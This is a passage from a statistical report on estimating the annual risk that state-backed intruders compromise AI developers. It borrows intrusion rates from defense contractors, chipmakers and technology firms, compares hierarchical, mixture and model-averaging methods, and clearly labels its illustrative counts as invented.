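| Defense contractors | Senate Armed Services Committee, FBI notices | 9 | 79 | June 2012–May 2013 | FBI | Yes |
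| Defense contractors | Senate Armed Services Committee, DC3 members | 10 | up to 9 | June 2012–May 2013 | Contractors and DC3 | Yes |
| Defense contractors | Senate Armed Services Committee, 11 firms asked | 11 | about 5 | First half of 2013 | Contractors, FBI and Defense Department | Yes |
| Defense contractors | GAO | | | September 2015–2021 | Contractors | No |
| Defense contractors | DC3 | | | 2025 | DC3 | No |
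| Chipmakers | Chen and colleagues | more than 7, sponsor unproven | | 2018–2019 | CyCraft | No |
| Chipmakers | NXP | 1 | | 2017–2020 | Press | No |
| Chipmakers | ASML | | | 2015 | ASML | No |
| Chipmakers | Proofpoint | 0 known | | March–June 2025 | Proofpoint | No |
| Large technology firms | Google | 1 | | December 2009 | Google | No |
| Large technology firms | Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, F5 | 3 or 4 | | 2023–2025 | The firms themselves | No |
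| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | 0 confirmed | about 11 | 2023–2026 | The firms and the press | Yes |

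## How strongly should an estimate borrow when there are only a few sectors?

How much the estimate for AI developers borrows from other sectors depends on τ, the between-sector spread. Analysts prefer to estimate τ from the data, but here there are only three established sectors to estimate it from. The public record does not give comparable rates even for those three, so the calculations below use the invented counts again.

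### Estimating the spread from three sectors

The invented rates for contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms are 0.060, 0.040 and 0.020 intrusions per firm-year. Their logarithms are −2.81, −3.22 and −3.91, which have a variance of 0.309. Some of that variance is due to chance, since sectors with identical underlying rates would still record different counts. Chance adds a variance of about one divided by the number of intrusions, or 1/12, 1/6 and 1/5 for the three sectors, which averages 0.15. Subtracting that average from 0.309 leaves 0.159, and the square root gives τ ≈ 0.4.

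A 95% interval around that estimate runs from 0 to about 3.5. The three records are only 1.5 times as probable at τ = 0.4 as at τ = 0, and only 1.8 times as probable as at τ = 1. These data therefore provide little evidence against the view that all sectors are the same, or the view that they differ enormously.

The next table shows how much the strength of borrowing matters for a new sector with no records of its own. The typical rate is 0.036, the geometric mean of the three sectors' rates. The last column uses a relationship that *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes for medical studies. For intrusion rates, it implies that other sectors' records are worth at most 1/τ² intrusions to the new sector, however long those records are. Dividing by 0.036 converts this limit to firm-years.

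| τ | 95% range for the new sector's rate | Annual compromise probability | Most that borrowed records can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.017 to 0.080 | 1.6% to 7.7% | about 170 firm-years |
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.26 | 0.5% to 23% | about 28 firm-years |
| 2 | 0.0007 to 1.8 | 0.07% to 84% | about 7 firm-years |

These figures are approximate. The calculation treats the logarithm of each rate as normally distributed, which is crude for counts of five and six. It also ignores differences between firms in the same sector. Those differences would make the counts noisier, so accounting for them would lower the estimate of τ. Finally, the calculation treats the typical rate as exactly 0.036. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate alone would widen the range in the first row to roughly 0.013 to 0.10.

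As with the group average, longer records from the same sectors would not improve the estimate of τ much. Even an analyst who knew the three rates exactly would have a 95% interval for τ of 0.29 to 3.5. With ten sectors and the same scatter, the interval would be 0.38 to 1.0. Splitting contractors into aircraft makers, shipbuilders and so on would increase the nominal number of sectors, but the spread among kinds of contractor is a poor guide to how far AI developers differ from all of them.

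### Choosing a prior for the spread

Because the data leave τ so uncertain, the estimates depend heavily on its prior. For years the usual default was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on τ², with ε set to a small number such as 0.001. This prior simplifies the algebra and looks neutral.

Gelman (2006) showed in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the inverse-gamma prior is not neutral. Counts can never rule out that all groups share one rate, which would mean a spread of zero. The prior concentrates probability near zero, and closer to zero as ε shrinks. An analyst who makes ε smaller to be less opinionated therefore pushes the model toward complete pooling. The invented data show this effect.

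| Prior | Median τ after seeing the three sectors |
|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 1 | 0.89 |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.000001 | 0.06 |
| Uniform on τ | 0.93 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.51 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.35 |

Gelman's usual recommendation was a uniform prior on the standard deviation itself, which worked well in his example of coaching programs at eight schools. When he kept only three of the schools, the same prior allowed absurdly large spreads. It does so here too, leaving about a 5% chance that τ exceeds 10. For fewer than about five groups he suggested the half-t family, with density proportional to

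(1 + (τ/A)²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

for positive τ. The scale A sets roughly how large a spread the analyst considers plausible, and ν sets how quickly the probability falls away beyond it. Setting ν = 1 gives the half-Cauchy distribution, which has a very long tail, while a very large ν gives the half-normal, the positive half of a bell curve. In the post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), Gelman reported that he had come to favor a half-normal with a scale of 1.

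The prior's tail matters more for logarithms of rates than for test scores. Röver and colleagues compare priors that all have a median τ of 1. Under the half-normal, 95% of new groups fall within a factor of about 26 of the typical rate, but under the half-Cauchy that factor is about 24,000, which is implausible for intrusions. The old default, the inverse-gamma prior, still has some support. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found less bias in most settings with half-t priors, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

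Röver and colleagues, writing specifically for analyses of two to five studies, advise choosing the prior by asking what ratio between groups would be surprising. At τ = 1, two randomly chosen groups typically differ by a factor of 2.6. For comparisons between treated and untreated patients, they suggest a half-normal prior on τ with a scale of 0.5. They double the scale to 1 for raw event rates, which vary more because no comparison group cancels out local conditions. Intrusion rates are raw event rates, so the wider prior fits them better. It puts 95% of new sectors within a factor of nine of the typical rate.

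With the narrower prior, the invented data move the median of τ only from 0.34 to 0.35, so the analyst's estimate stays almost exactly where it started. With the wider prior, the median moves somewhat more, from 0.67 to 0.51. Röver and colleagues accept this outcome and say that anyone using such a prior must be willing to stand by the result when the data add little. They also recommend choosing the prior in advance, because analysts who run many versions may be tempted to pick the one they like.

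Medical statisticians can check their priors against thousands of earlier analyses. In one large archive, the modeled spread for comparisons of odds had a median of 0.28, with 5% of values above 1.16. Nobody has an archive of intrusion rates by sector. The spread of ordinary data breaches across industries might be a substitute, if an analyst assumes that criminals and spies favor some industries over others to a similar degree.

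A larger τ makes the estimates borrow less, which can lower a sector's estimated intrusion rate even as it makes the estimate more uncertain. Security planners should therefore be wary of regarding too large a τ as the safer mistake, as Röver and colleagues note statisticians often do. In the three-level model, raising τ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the median estimate for AI developers from about 0.030 to 0.019, because their 20 years without a recorded intrusion then count for more. The upper limit rises only slightly, from about 0.07 to 0.08.

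### What cancer trials found

Cancer researchers have tested this kind of borrowing more thoroughly than anyone else. A basket trial gives one drug to patients whose tumors share a genetic mutation but arise in different organs. Each tumor type has few patients, so statisticians borrow across types. The types are sometimes alike, but often they are not. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites the MyPathway trial, in which response to a pair of drugs varied greatly among tumor types with the same genetic change.

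Complete pooling does badly in such cases. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* points out that the pooled result mostly reflects whichever types enrolled the most patients, and mentions a trial whose groups ranged from 4 to 26 patients. Completely pooling the invented intrusion data has the same flaw, since large technology firms supply 250 of the 620 firm-years and AI developers only 20.

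Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, doubted that hierarchical models could learn how much tumor types differ well enough to settle how much to borrow. In their simulations, the outcomes contained too little information to determine whether borrowing was appropriate. They thought simple pooling could still be useful where there was a strong scientific reason to expect the same response in every tumor type, so in effect the decision has to come from outside the data.

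Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed and measured the problem. They simulated 5,000 trials per scenario, with four tumor types and up to 30 patients in each. The drug counted as ineffective if its response rate was 20% or less. They tuned every method to a 10% false positive rate when the drug worked in no tumor type.

| True response rates | What the column entries measure | No borrowing | Hierarchical model | Chu and Yuan's method |
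|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four types | Chance of detecting that the drug works | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| 45% in two types, 20% in two | False positives in the types at 20% | 10% | 40% | 11% |
| 45% in three types, 20% in one | False positives in the type at 20% | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| 35% in one type, 15% in three | Chance of detecting that the drug works in the type at 35% | 72% | 41% | 67% |

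Borrowing raised the chance of detecting a useful drug from 72% to 97% when the four tumor types were alike, but when one type differed from the other three, the model pulled its estimate toward theirs. Chu and Yuan explain that the spread is a variance between tumor types, so the sample size for estimating it is the number of types, no matter how many patients enroll.

This setting closely resembles the intrusion problem. Both have four groups, and a tumor type with 30 patients and a 20% to 45% response rate produces about 6 to 14 responses, compared with 5 to 12 intrusions in each established sector. A security planner should worry about the bottom row, because if AI developers suffer far more intrusions than everyone else, a model that borrows heavily from the other sectors is likely to miss the difference.

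Part of the problem was the prior in Chu and Yuan's hierarchical model, an inverse-gamma with tiny parameters. A half-normal prior reduced the 40% in the table to 33% and the 55% to 49%, but both are still several times the 10% target.

Instead of estimating the spread, their own remedy measures how unevenly the responses fall across types, then converts that measure into an amount of borrowing through a formula that the researchers fix before the trial. The formula almost eliminates borrowing when the types look different, but it also loses most of the gain from borrowing when they are alike. When three types had a true response rate of 30%, which is useful but below the trial's 35% target, the false positive rate for the fourth rose to 20%. The method would be hard to apply to intrusions because tuning it requires the analyst to state in advance which rates count as normal and which as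 elevated.

### Letting a sector leave the pool

In 2016, Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a different fix, the exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture. Each group's rate comes from the common distribution with probability w, or from a separate prior, unaffected by the other groups, with probability 1 − w. The data update w for each group, so one unusual group can leave the pool while the rest continue to borrow from each other.

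Wojciekowski, in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reruns that paper's example of a drug trial in ten kinds of sarcoma, a family of cancers. Each kind had between 2 and 29 patients, and the model gave each an even chance of being estimated separately from the others. For a four-group trial design, Neuenschwander and colleagues used two pools, centered on response rates of 10% and 30%. Each pool got a quarter of the prior weight, and the remaining half went to separate estimation. An analyst of intrusions could similarly set up one pool for lightly targeted sectors and another for heavily targeted ones.

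Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, tested the mixture against other methods in simulated trials of five tumor types with 13 patients each. When the drug worked in only one type, the false positive rate in the others was 17% with an ordinary hierarchical model and 12% with the mixture, against a target of 10%. The mixture's rate rose to 16% when the drug worked in four of the five types, while the ordinary model's error rate reached 42% in the worst of the mixed scenarios. When the drug worked in all five, the mixture still had a modest benefit, detecting the effect 92% of the time compared with 88% for separate analyses.

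Defenders of borrowing can also argue that methods should be judged on all groups together. Daniells and colleagues ran 20,000 further trials with randomly chosen response rates and counted how often each method reached the right conclusion for all five types. Separate analyses did so in 58% of trials, the ordinary hierarchical model in 63% and the mixture in 64%. Borrowing therefore seems to help a drug company that must make many decisions, though not necessarily a planner concerned with one unusual group.

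Daniells and colleagues found that the mixture's weights respond too little to the data, and proposed calculating them from how similar the groups' results are. The strictest version also lets groups borrow only from others with exactly the same raw response rate. That kept the false positive rate close to 11% even in the worst case, but it would prevent AI developers, whose raw rate is zero, from borrowing, because no established sector has that rate.

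Statisticians have continued to extend the mixture. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* (2025) considers a group that joins after others have begun to share information, as AI developers do here. *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* (2025) adds data from earlier studies. Statisticians still don't agree on which method is best, and *Response Rate Estimation in Basket Trials* (2025) compares seven Bayesian ways of borrowing.

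### The mixture applied to AI developers

The gamma-Poisson model makes the mixture easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the pool is Gamma(2, 50), the earlier prior for chipmakers, with an average of 0.04 intrusions per firm-year. The separate prior is Gamma(0.5, 5), with an average of 0.1 and a strength of only five firm-years. It allows rates near zero and gives a one in twenty chance of a rate above 0.38. The analyst starts with half the weight on each prior and, for simplicity, assumes that all five developers share the same rate.

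The chance of no intrusions in t firm-years is (β/(β + t))^α. For 20 firm-years this is

pool: (50/70)² = 0.510

separate: (5/25)^0.5 = 0.447

so the updated weight on the pool is 0.510/(0.510 + 0.447), or 53%. Twenty firm-years with no recorded intrusion have moved the analyst by three percentage points. Someone who began at 10% would end at 11%, and someone who began at 90% would end at 91%. The developers' actual record, about 11 firm-years with no confirmed state-backed intrusion, would move an even split to 55%.

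More time would not steadily strengthen the case for pooling either. The first years without an intrusion would favor the pool slightly, because the separate prior puts the expected number of intrusions higher. Later ones would count against it, because only the separate prior gives much probability to rates near zero. After 100 firm-years without an intrusion, the weight on the pool would be down to 34%. Intrusions would be more informative, but we would need several.

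| Intrusions in 20 firm-years | Weight on the pool | Rate if pooled | Rate if separate | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.043 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.071 | 0.140 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

With no intrusions observed, the estimated annual probability of compromise is 2.8% if the developers belong to the pool, 1.9% if they stand alone, and 2.4% for the mixture. The stand-alone estimate is lowest, even though its prior had the higher mean, because that prior is weak and data without intrusions lower the estimate quickly.

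The answer also depends on the prior used for the separate estimate. An analyst who suspects heavy targeting might replace Gamma(0.5, 5) with Gamma(2, 10), which has a mean of 0.2 and makes very low rates unlikely. Twenty years without a recorded intrusion then raise the pool's weight from 50% to 82%, and the mixture gives an annual probability of 3.4%. But if only one intrusion in ten becomes known, those 20 years provide only as much evidence as two years of full disclosure. The pool's weight then rises to only 57%, and the annual probability is 8.5%, provided the priors describe actual rather than recorded intrusions. The assumption about disclosure affects the estimate much more than the choice between pooling and not pooling did in the original example.

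Some researchers estimate w from the data by giving it a prior. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* (2025) uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is symmetric around one half. For a single sector, this gives the same 53% as fixing w at one half, because w still averages one half.

A more useful approach is to report how far w would have to move to change a decision. Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, call this a tipping-point analysis and apply it to a drug's effect in a subgroup of patients. For the planner described earlier, isolating the research network is worth paying for if the annual probability of intrusion is above 4%. With the original separate prior there is no tipping point, because both components give probabilities below 4%. With the heavy-targeting prior and full disclosure, isolation is worth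 paying for only if the planner starts with a weight of less than about 30% on the pool. People may find it easier to argue about whether AI developers have at least a 30% chance of resembling the other sectors than to defend an exact probability.

### Choosing which sectors to borrow from

With the mixture, the estimate for AI developers borrows either from all the other sectors or from none. Multisource exchangeability models, which Kaizer and colleagues introduced in 2018, allow for every possible set of sectors to borrow from. With three established sectors there are eight sets, from none of them to all of them. The model averages the estimates from all eight, giving more weight to the sets that fit the data better. "Exchangeable" has a stricter meaning in these models, since the members of a set share one rate.

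If the eight sets start with equal weights of 12.5% and every distinct rate has the Gamma(0.5, 5) prior, the invented data give the most weight to the set that joins AI developers to chipmakers and large technology firms, but that weight is only 22%. Adding the weights of all the sets that include a sector gives the probability that AI developers share that sector's rate. This probability starts at 50% for each sector, and the data change it to 67% for chipmakers, 55% for large technology firms and 46% for contractors.

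Even the ranking, which puts chipmakers first, is misleading. When each sector is considered separately, the AI developers' record fits large technology firms best, because those firms have the lowest intrusion rate. Chipmakers rank first because their rate lies between those of the other two sectors, which makes it plausible to group them with either. Their lead therefore comes mainly from how the established sectors compare with one another, and hardly at all from the AI developers' own record.

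Clustering models go further and divide all the sectors into groups. Four sectors can be grouped in 15 ways. The most common version, the Dirichlet process, assigns sectors to groups one at a time. Each new sector joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of sectors already in it, or starts its own with probability proportional to a constant M. If AI developers come last, their prior chance of standing alone is M/(M + 3), which is 25% when M is 1 and 77% when M is 10. With so few sectors, M is as hard to estimate from the data as τ.

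The Dirichlet process also doesn't take into account what the sectors are. Before any counts are observed, AI developers are as likely to be grouped with contractors as with large technology firms. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) addresses that limitation for a cancer trial whose disease subtypes the researchers did not consider interchangeable. Its prior also divides the subtypes into random clusters, but it allows some subtypes to be more likely than others to share a cluster. For intrusions, such a prior could make AI developers more likely to be grouped with large technology firms because attackers can reach both in similar ways. The analyst would still have to make that judgment, but it would be explicit in the prior, where others could dispute it.

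A sector may also resemble others in one respect but not in another. In 2026, *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* extended the mixture to trials that measure both a drug's benefit and its toxicity. A tumor type can share information on both outcomes, on either one alone, or on neither, and each of the four possibilities has its own prior probability. The same structure could be applied to intrusions, which were split earlier into attempts and their chance of success. The estimate for AI developers could borrow from chipmakers, whose secrets attract similar attackers, on the number of attempts but not on the chance of success. This would require separate counts of attempts and successes in each sector, and little such data is public beyond Proofpoint's count of 15 to 20 targeted organizations in Taiwan's chip industry.

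## How does the choice of grouping change the estimated annual probability?

To show how much the grouping matters, the calculations below vary only the firms that supply the borrowed rate. The invented AI developers keep their record of no intrusions in 20 firm-years, all five share one rate, and the prior strength β stays at 50 firm-years.

### One record, four estimates

| AI developers borrow from | Source rate | Estimated rate for AI developers | Annual compromise probability | Chance of an intrusion at one or more of the five |
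|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 0.020 | 0.014 | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| All three sectors | 0.038 | 0.027 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Chipmakers | 0.040 | 0.029 | 2.8% | 12.9% |
| Defense contractors | 0.060 | 0.043 | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The estimate triples from the top row to the bottom. The planner described earlier, for whom isolating a research network is worthwhile if the annual probability of intrusion exceeds 4%, would isolate it if the estimate uses data from defense contractors and leave it connected if the estimate uses data from any other group.

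The effect is this large because the developers have no intrusions of their own. If the source rate is m, the prior has α = mβ, and after t firm-years without an intrusion the estimate is

mβ/(β + t) = m × β/(β + t)

With β = 50 and t = 20, the last factor is 0.71 for every grouping. The developers' clean record therefore lowers all four estimates by 29% and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Borrowing from contractors instead of large technology firms triples the estimate.

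The estimates also depend on the assumption that the developers share one rate. If each developer had its own rate, updated only on its own four clean years, the factor would be 50/54, or 0.93. The estimates would then run from 0.019 to 0.056, still a threefold difference between the groupings, and the chance of an intrusion at one or more of the five would run from 8.8% to 24.1%.

### What narrows the range

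Holding β at 50 makes the model assume that contractors resemble one another more closely than large technology firms do. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution, as a fraction of its mean, is 1/√α, which is 58% for contractors and 100% for large technology firms. An analyst could instead fix α at 2, which gives every group the same relative spread, 71%. The prior strength then becomes 100 firm-years for large technology firms, 50 for chipmakers and 33 for contractors.

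| AI developers borrow from | β = 50, no intrusions | α = 2, no intrusions | β = 50, one intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| All three sectors | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Chipmakers | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Defense contractors | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

With α fixed, the highest estimate is 2.25 times the lowest, down from three times. The developers' own record now gets 38% of the weight when combined with the contractors' rate but only 17% when combined with the technology firms' rate, so it lowers the high estimate more than the low one. The annual probability falls below 4% in every row, and the planner leaves the network connected regardless of which sector's rate is used. Fixing α is easier to defend when rates differ by multiples, as the three-level model assumes, but few readers of a risk estimate would think to ask which parameter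 the analyst held fixed.

Discovering one intrusion narrows the range further in relative terms, because it adds 1/70, or 0.014, to every estimate, which doubles the lowest and raises the highest by a third. If an analyst borrows from large technology firms, finding one intrusion at a developer raises the estimate as much as switching to chipmakers would.

### Moving one firm

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one of the large technology firms suffered one intrusion in its four years of training frontier models. Moving those years to the AI sector gives it 1 intrusion in 24 firm-years and leaves the technology firms with 4 in 246. If the estimate for AI developers borrows from technology firms with β = 50, the move raises it from 0.014 to about 0.025.

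The estimate rises even though the borrowed rate falls by almost a fifth, to 0.016, because a single intrusion counts for much more among 24 firm-years than among 250. That intrusion contributed about 0.003 to the developers' estimate when it was in the technology record, and it contributes 0.014 now that it is in their own record. Reclassifying one firm for four years therefore moves the estimate most of the way to the figure for chipmakers, although no intrusion count has changed.

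All of these figures treat the source rates as known, but five or twelve intrusions are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 90% interval is 0.008 to 0.042 for the technology firms' rate and 0.035 to 0.097 for the contractors'. After the same 29% reduction, the developers' estimate ranges from 0.006 to 0.030 when they are grouped with technology firms and from 0.025 to 0.069 when they are grouped with contractors. These ranges overlap, so some of the threefold difference between groupings may be due to chance.

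### The same calculation with real counts

Only two sectors have real counts with usable denominators. The Senate Armed Services Committee provides the figures for transport contractors, and disclosures by Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and F5 give a weaker figure for large technology firms. The AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) have had no confirmed state-backed intrusion in about 11 firm-years. With β still at 50, the common factor is 50/61, or 0.82.

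| AI developers borrow from | Intrusions in firm-years | Estimated rate | Annual compromise probability | Chance of an intrusion at one or more of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 3 in about 195 | 0.013 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Technology firms and contractors (FBI count) | 12 in about 274 | 0.036 | 3.5% | 10% |
| Contractors (FBI count) | 9 in 79 | 0.093 | 8.8% | 24% |
| Contractors (committee's total) | at least 20 in 79 | 0.21 | 19% | 46% |

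The real counts give a much wider range of estimated rates than the invented ones. The estimated rate is more than seven times higher using the FBI's count of contractors than using technology firms. It more than doubles again using the committee's total for the same contractors in the same year.

Much of the gap between the sectors could come from how the intrusions were counted. The FBI used its own files, while the technology firms' count includes only intrusions they disclosed publicly. If those firms disclose one state-backed intrusion in ten, roughly the share that Transportation Command heard about, their actual rate is about 0.15, higher than the FBI's figure for contractors. The developers' 11 years without a disclosed intrusion would then count as about one year with full disclosure. Pooling them with technology firms would give an annual probability of 14% instead of 1.2%, so the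 grouping with the lowest estimate could become the one with the highest.

A β of 50 is also hard to reconcile with the real data. The contractors' repeat events implied a prior strength of about 6 firm-years, although with great uncertainty. At that strength, the estimate based on the FBI's count falls from 0.093 to 0.040, and the one based on technology firms falls from 0.013 to 0.005. The lower β more than halves both estimates but leaves the ratio between them about the same.

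Chipmakers are missing from the table because their intrusion count has no usable denominator.

### Grouping by something other than industry

Firms are usually grouped by industry because industry codes are easy to look up, but the codes suit this problem badly because the North American classification puts chipmakers and aircraft manufacturers together under manufacturing, and software publishers under information. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses that classification for incidents of every kind, not only state-backed ones. A typical manufacturing firm has an 11.2% chance of an incident in a year, and a typical information firm 8.4%. Entertainment has the lowest probability of the eight sectors charted, at 4.1%, so the choice of industry changes the probability by a factor of 2.7 at most. The differences between sectors also change over time, and the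 probability for manufacturing was about 2% fifteen years earlier.

Size seems to make a far bigger difference. Cyentia compares the number of incidents in each revenue tier with the number of firms in it. On that index, firms with revenue under $10 million score 0.53 and firms above $100 billion score 620, a ratio of more than a thousand. Part of that ratio comes from publicity, because the study relies on public records and breaches at well-known firms are more likely to appear in them. The index also counts every incident at a firm, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in the chance of having at least one.

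Other studies estimate a smaller effect of size. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) found that a company's chance of a breach grew with its market value raised to the power of about 0.6, so a company worth ten times as much was about four times as likely to be breached. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) found that large Canadian businesses were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small ones to have had an incident, while medium-sized businesses were no more likely than small ones.

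If the large technology firms in the invented data were worth ten times as much as the average AI developer, applying the 0.6 power would cut their rate by a factor of four before it is used for the developers, and the estimate would fall from 0.014 to 0.004. If the developers were instead worth ten times as much as the technology firms, the estimate would rise to 0.057. An analyst has to choose a measure of size first, because a developer with a few thousand employees can still be among the most valuable companies in the world. The 0.6 also comes from thefts of personal data, and a spy looking for model weights has less reason to prefer a company with many customers.

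Grouping by security level would put a developer with firms that are equally hard to break into. Grouping by size would produce different groups. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US government's Office of Financial Research, found that in most of the eight sectors it studied, security preparedness scores were lowest among firms in the middle of the revenue range. Matching a developer to other mid-sized firms would therefore tend to select poorly prepared companies. Matching on security directly requires a rating for every comparison firm on a common scale, and RAND's levels cover only AI developers.

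The remaining option is to group firms by what the attacker wants from them. This follows the attacker's reasoning most closely, and it cuts across industries. Suppose, in the invented data, that weapons designers account for 80 of the contractors' 200 firm-years and 8 of their 12 intrusions. Weapons designers and chipmakers both hold technology a state would like to copy, and grouping them together gives 14 intrusions in 230 firm-years and an estimate for AI developers of 0.043. The remaining contractors and the large technology firms have 9 intrusions in 370 firm-years, which gives an estimate of 0.017.

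An analyst who groups firms this way has to classify them by what they hold, because sorting by what intruders took would drop firms that were never breached from the denominator. This grouping also leaves fewer real counts. Transport contractors hold shipping schedules and flight details more than designs, so the group would lose the only defense record with a proper denominator, and nothing comparable could replace it.

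Of these criteria, the asset attackers seek is the best justified but has the least data. Firm size has the most data, but for a different kind of attack. An analyst could reasonably group firms by asset and then adjust for size within each group, though every such refinement leaves fewer firm-years for estimating the borrowed rate.

### Averaging over groupings

An analyst who cannot choose between groupings can average over them, weighting each by how well it predicted the developers' record. According to the review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026), this approach is most attractive when several borrowing assumptions are plausible and none is strongly favored, as is the case here.

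This calculation gives each of the four groupings in the opening table a prior weight of 25%. The chance of no intrusions in 20 firm-years is (50/70)^α, which is 71% if the developers resemble technology firms and 36% if they resemble contractors. After 20 firm-years without an intrusion, the weights become 34% for technology firms, 25% for all three sectors, 24% for chipmakers and 17% for contractors. The weighted average is 0.026 intrusions per firm-year, or an annual probability of 2.5%.

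The average depends less on the starting weights than the estimate does on the choice of grouping. If the analyst puts half the weight on technology firms, a tenth on contractors and a fifth on each of the others, the average is 0.021. Swapping the weights on technology firms and contractors raises it by about half, to 0.032, whereas choosing one sector outright instead of the other changed the estimate by a factor of three. Because the average summarizes an unresolved disagreement, it should be reported with its upper limit. The rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.043 if the developers borrow from technology firms, 0.090 if they borrow from contractors, and about 0.07 under the equally weighted average.

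The multisource exchangeability models introduced earlier do this more systematically. *Borrowing from Supplemental Sources to Estimate Causal Effects from a Primary Data Source* (2020) gives 2^H borrowing patterns for H sources, so splitting the three sectors into ten subsectors would raise the number from eight to 1,024. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) presents a symmetric version that treats no group as the main one and estimates the probability that any given subset belongs together.

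With the invented data and the same priors as before, the eight patterns give estimates from 0.020 to 0.056 and a weighted average of 0.035, a third higher than the average over four groupings. In these models a developer that joins a sector takes on that sector's rate in full, so its 20 clean years are weighed against as many as 600 firm-years of other firms' records instead of a prior equivalent to 50 firm-years. An analyst who averages over groupings still has to decide how much information to borrow within each one.

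*Relaxed MEMs* (2026) points out that these models can also borrow too little when the main study is small, because small samples favor the pattern in which no source is exchangeable with the main one. This would be a problem for AI developers, who need to borrow because their own record is short. It does not happen in the invented data, where the weight on no borrowing falls from 12.5% to 9%.

The prior weights can also reflect what the analyst knows about the firms. In *CARB* (2026), a method for adding outside patients to a clinical trial's control group, each source's prior weight depends on how closely its patients match the trial's own, and the outcomes then update that weight. For intrusions, the weights could depend on the asset intruders seek and the firm's size and security level, so a single model could take the competing groupings as inputs. *CARB* also caps some outside sources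 at the size of the trial's own control group so that a large source cannot dominate. A similar limit here would cap β at 20, and the estimates would then range from 0.010 for technology firms to 0.030 for contractors.

### Woodward's three populations

The closest published problem to the AI developers' is estimating the risk that intruders compromise systems that let police or intelligence agencies decrypt private communications. Nobody has a record of how often this happens, so *Quantifying Compromise Risk in Exceptional Access Architectures Under Sparse and Indirect Evidence* (Woodward, 2026) estimates the risk from three populations that resemble these systems in different ways.

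| Population | Incidents | Systems × years | System-years | Rate per system-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government high-security systems | 6 | 50 × 13 | 650 | 0.92% |
| Certificate authorities | 11 | 130 × 19 | 2,470 | 0.45% |
| Large online platforms | 5 | 75 × 7 | 525 | 0.95% |

Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. The incidents in all three populations include thefts by insiders and criminals as well as by states, so these rates are not estimates of λ for anyone in this analysis. Only the method carries over, particularly Woodward's handling of the grouping.

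Woodward does not merge the three populations into one rate, arguing that the systems differ in ways a common rate would hide. The counts alone do not rule out a common rate. If all three populations shared one rate, 22 incidents in 3,645 system-years, the expected counts would be 3.9, 14.9 and 3.2. The observed counts were 6, 11 and 5, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.2). But the test is weak, since it would detect a difference at the usual 5% level only about a third of the time even if the observed rates were exactly right.

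Woodward merges two of the populations, government systems and certificate authorities, which gives a combined annual rate of 0.545% (17 incidents in 3,120 system-years). The counts alone would not suggest this pairing, since one rate is twice the other (p ≈ 0.14), while government systems and platforms have almost the same rate. Woodward pairs them because both concentrate cryptographic keys under a single operator. His choices of which populations to merge and which to keep separate therefore rest on a judgment about how the systems work, and there are too few incidents to overturn that judgment.

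Deciding which incidents to count also takes judgment. Six of the eleven at certificate authorities were management failures with no confirmed outside attacker. Leaving those out gives 5 in 2,470, and the three rates then differ by more than chance easily explains (p ≈ 0.01). For the platforms, stricter or looser criteria give 3 to 14 incidents, which changes that population's rate by a factor of almost five, more than the difference between any two populations. The denominators are also estimates. Woodward acknowledges that the number of government systems, estimated at 50, could be 35 or 75.

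Woodward multiplies each of these rates (λ) by a "targeting premium" of 3 to 15 for systems that would attract special attention from spies, then converts the result to a probability with 1 − exp(−λ × premium).

| Base rate from | × 3 | × 10 | × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities | 1.3% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Government systems and certificate authorities | 1.6% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| All three merged | 1.8% | 5.9% | 8.7% |
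| Government systems | 2.7% | 8.8% | 12.9% |

The row for all three merged follows from Woodward's counts, though he does not give it himself. His main range for systems built into telephone networks is 1.4% to 12.9% a year. The 12.9% is the bottom-right cell, and the 1.4% uses only the three government incidents most like an attack on such a system, multiplied by 3. Most of the range's width comes from the multiplier, because changing it within a row raises the probability almost fivefold, while changing the grouping within a column roughly doubles it.

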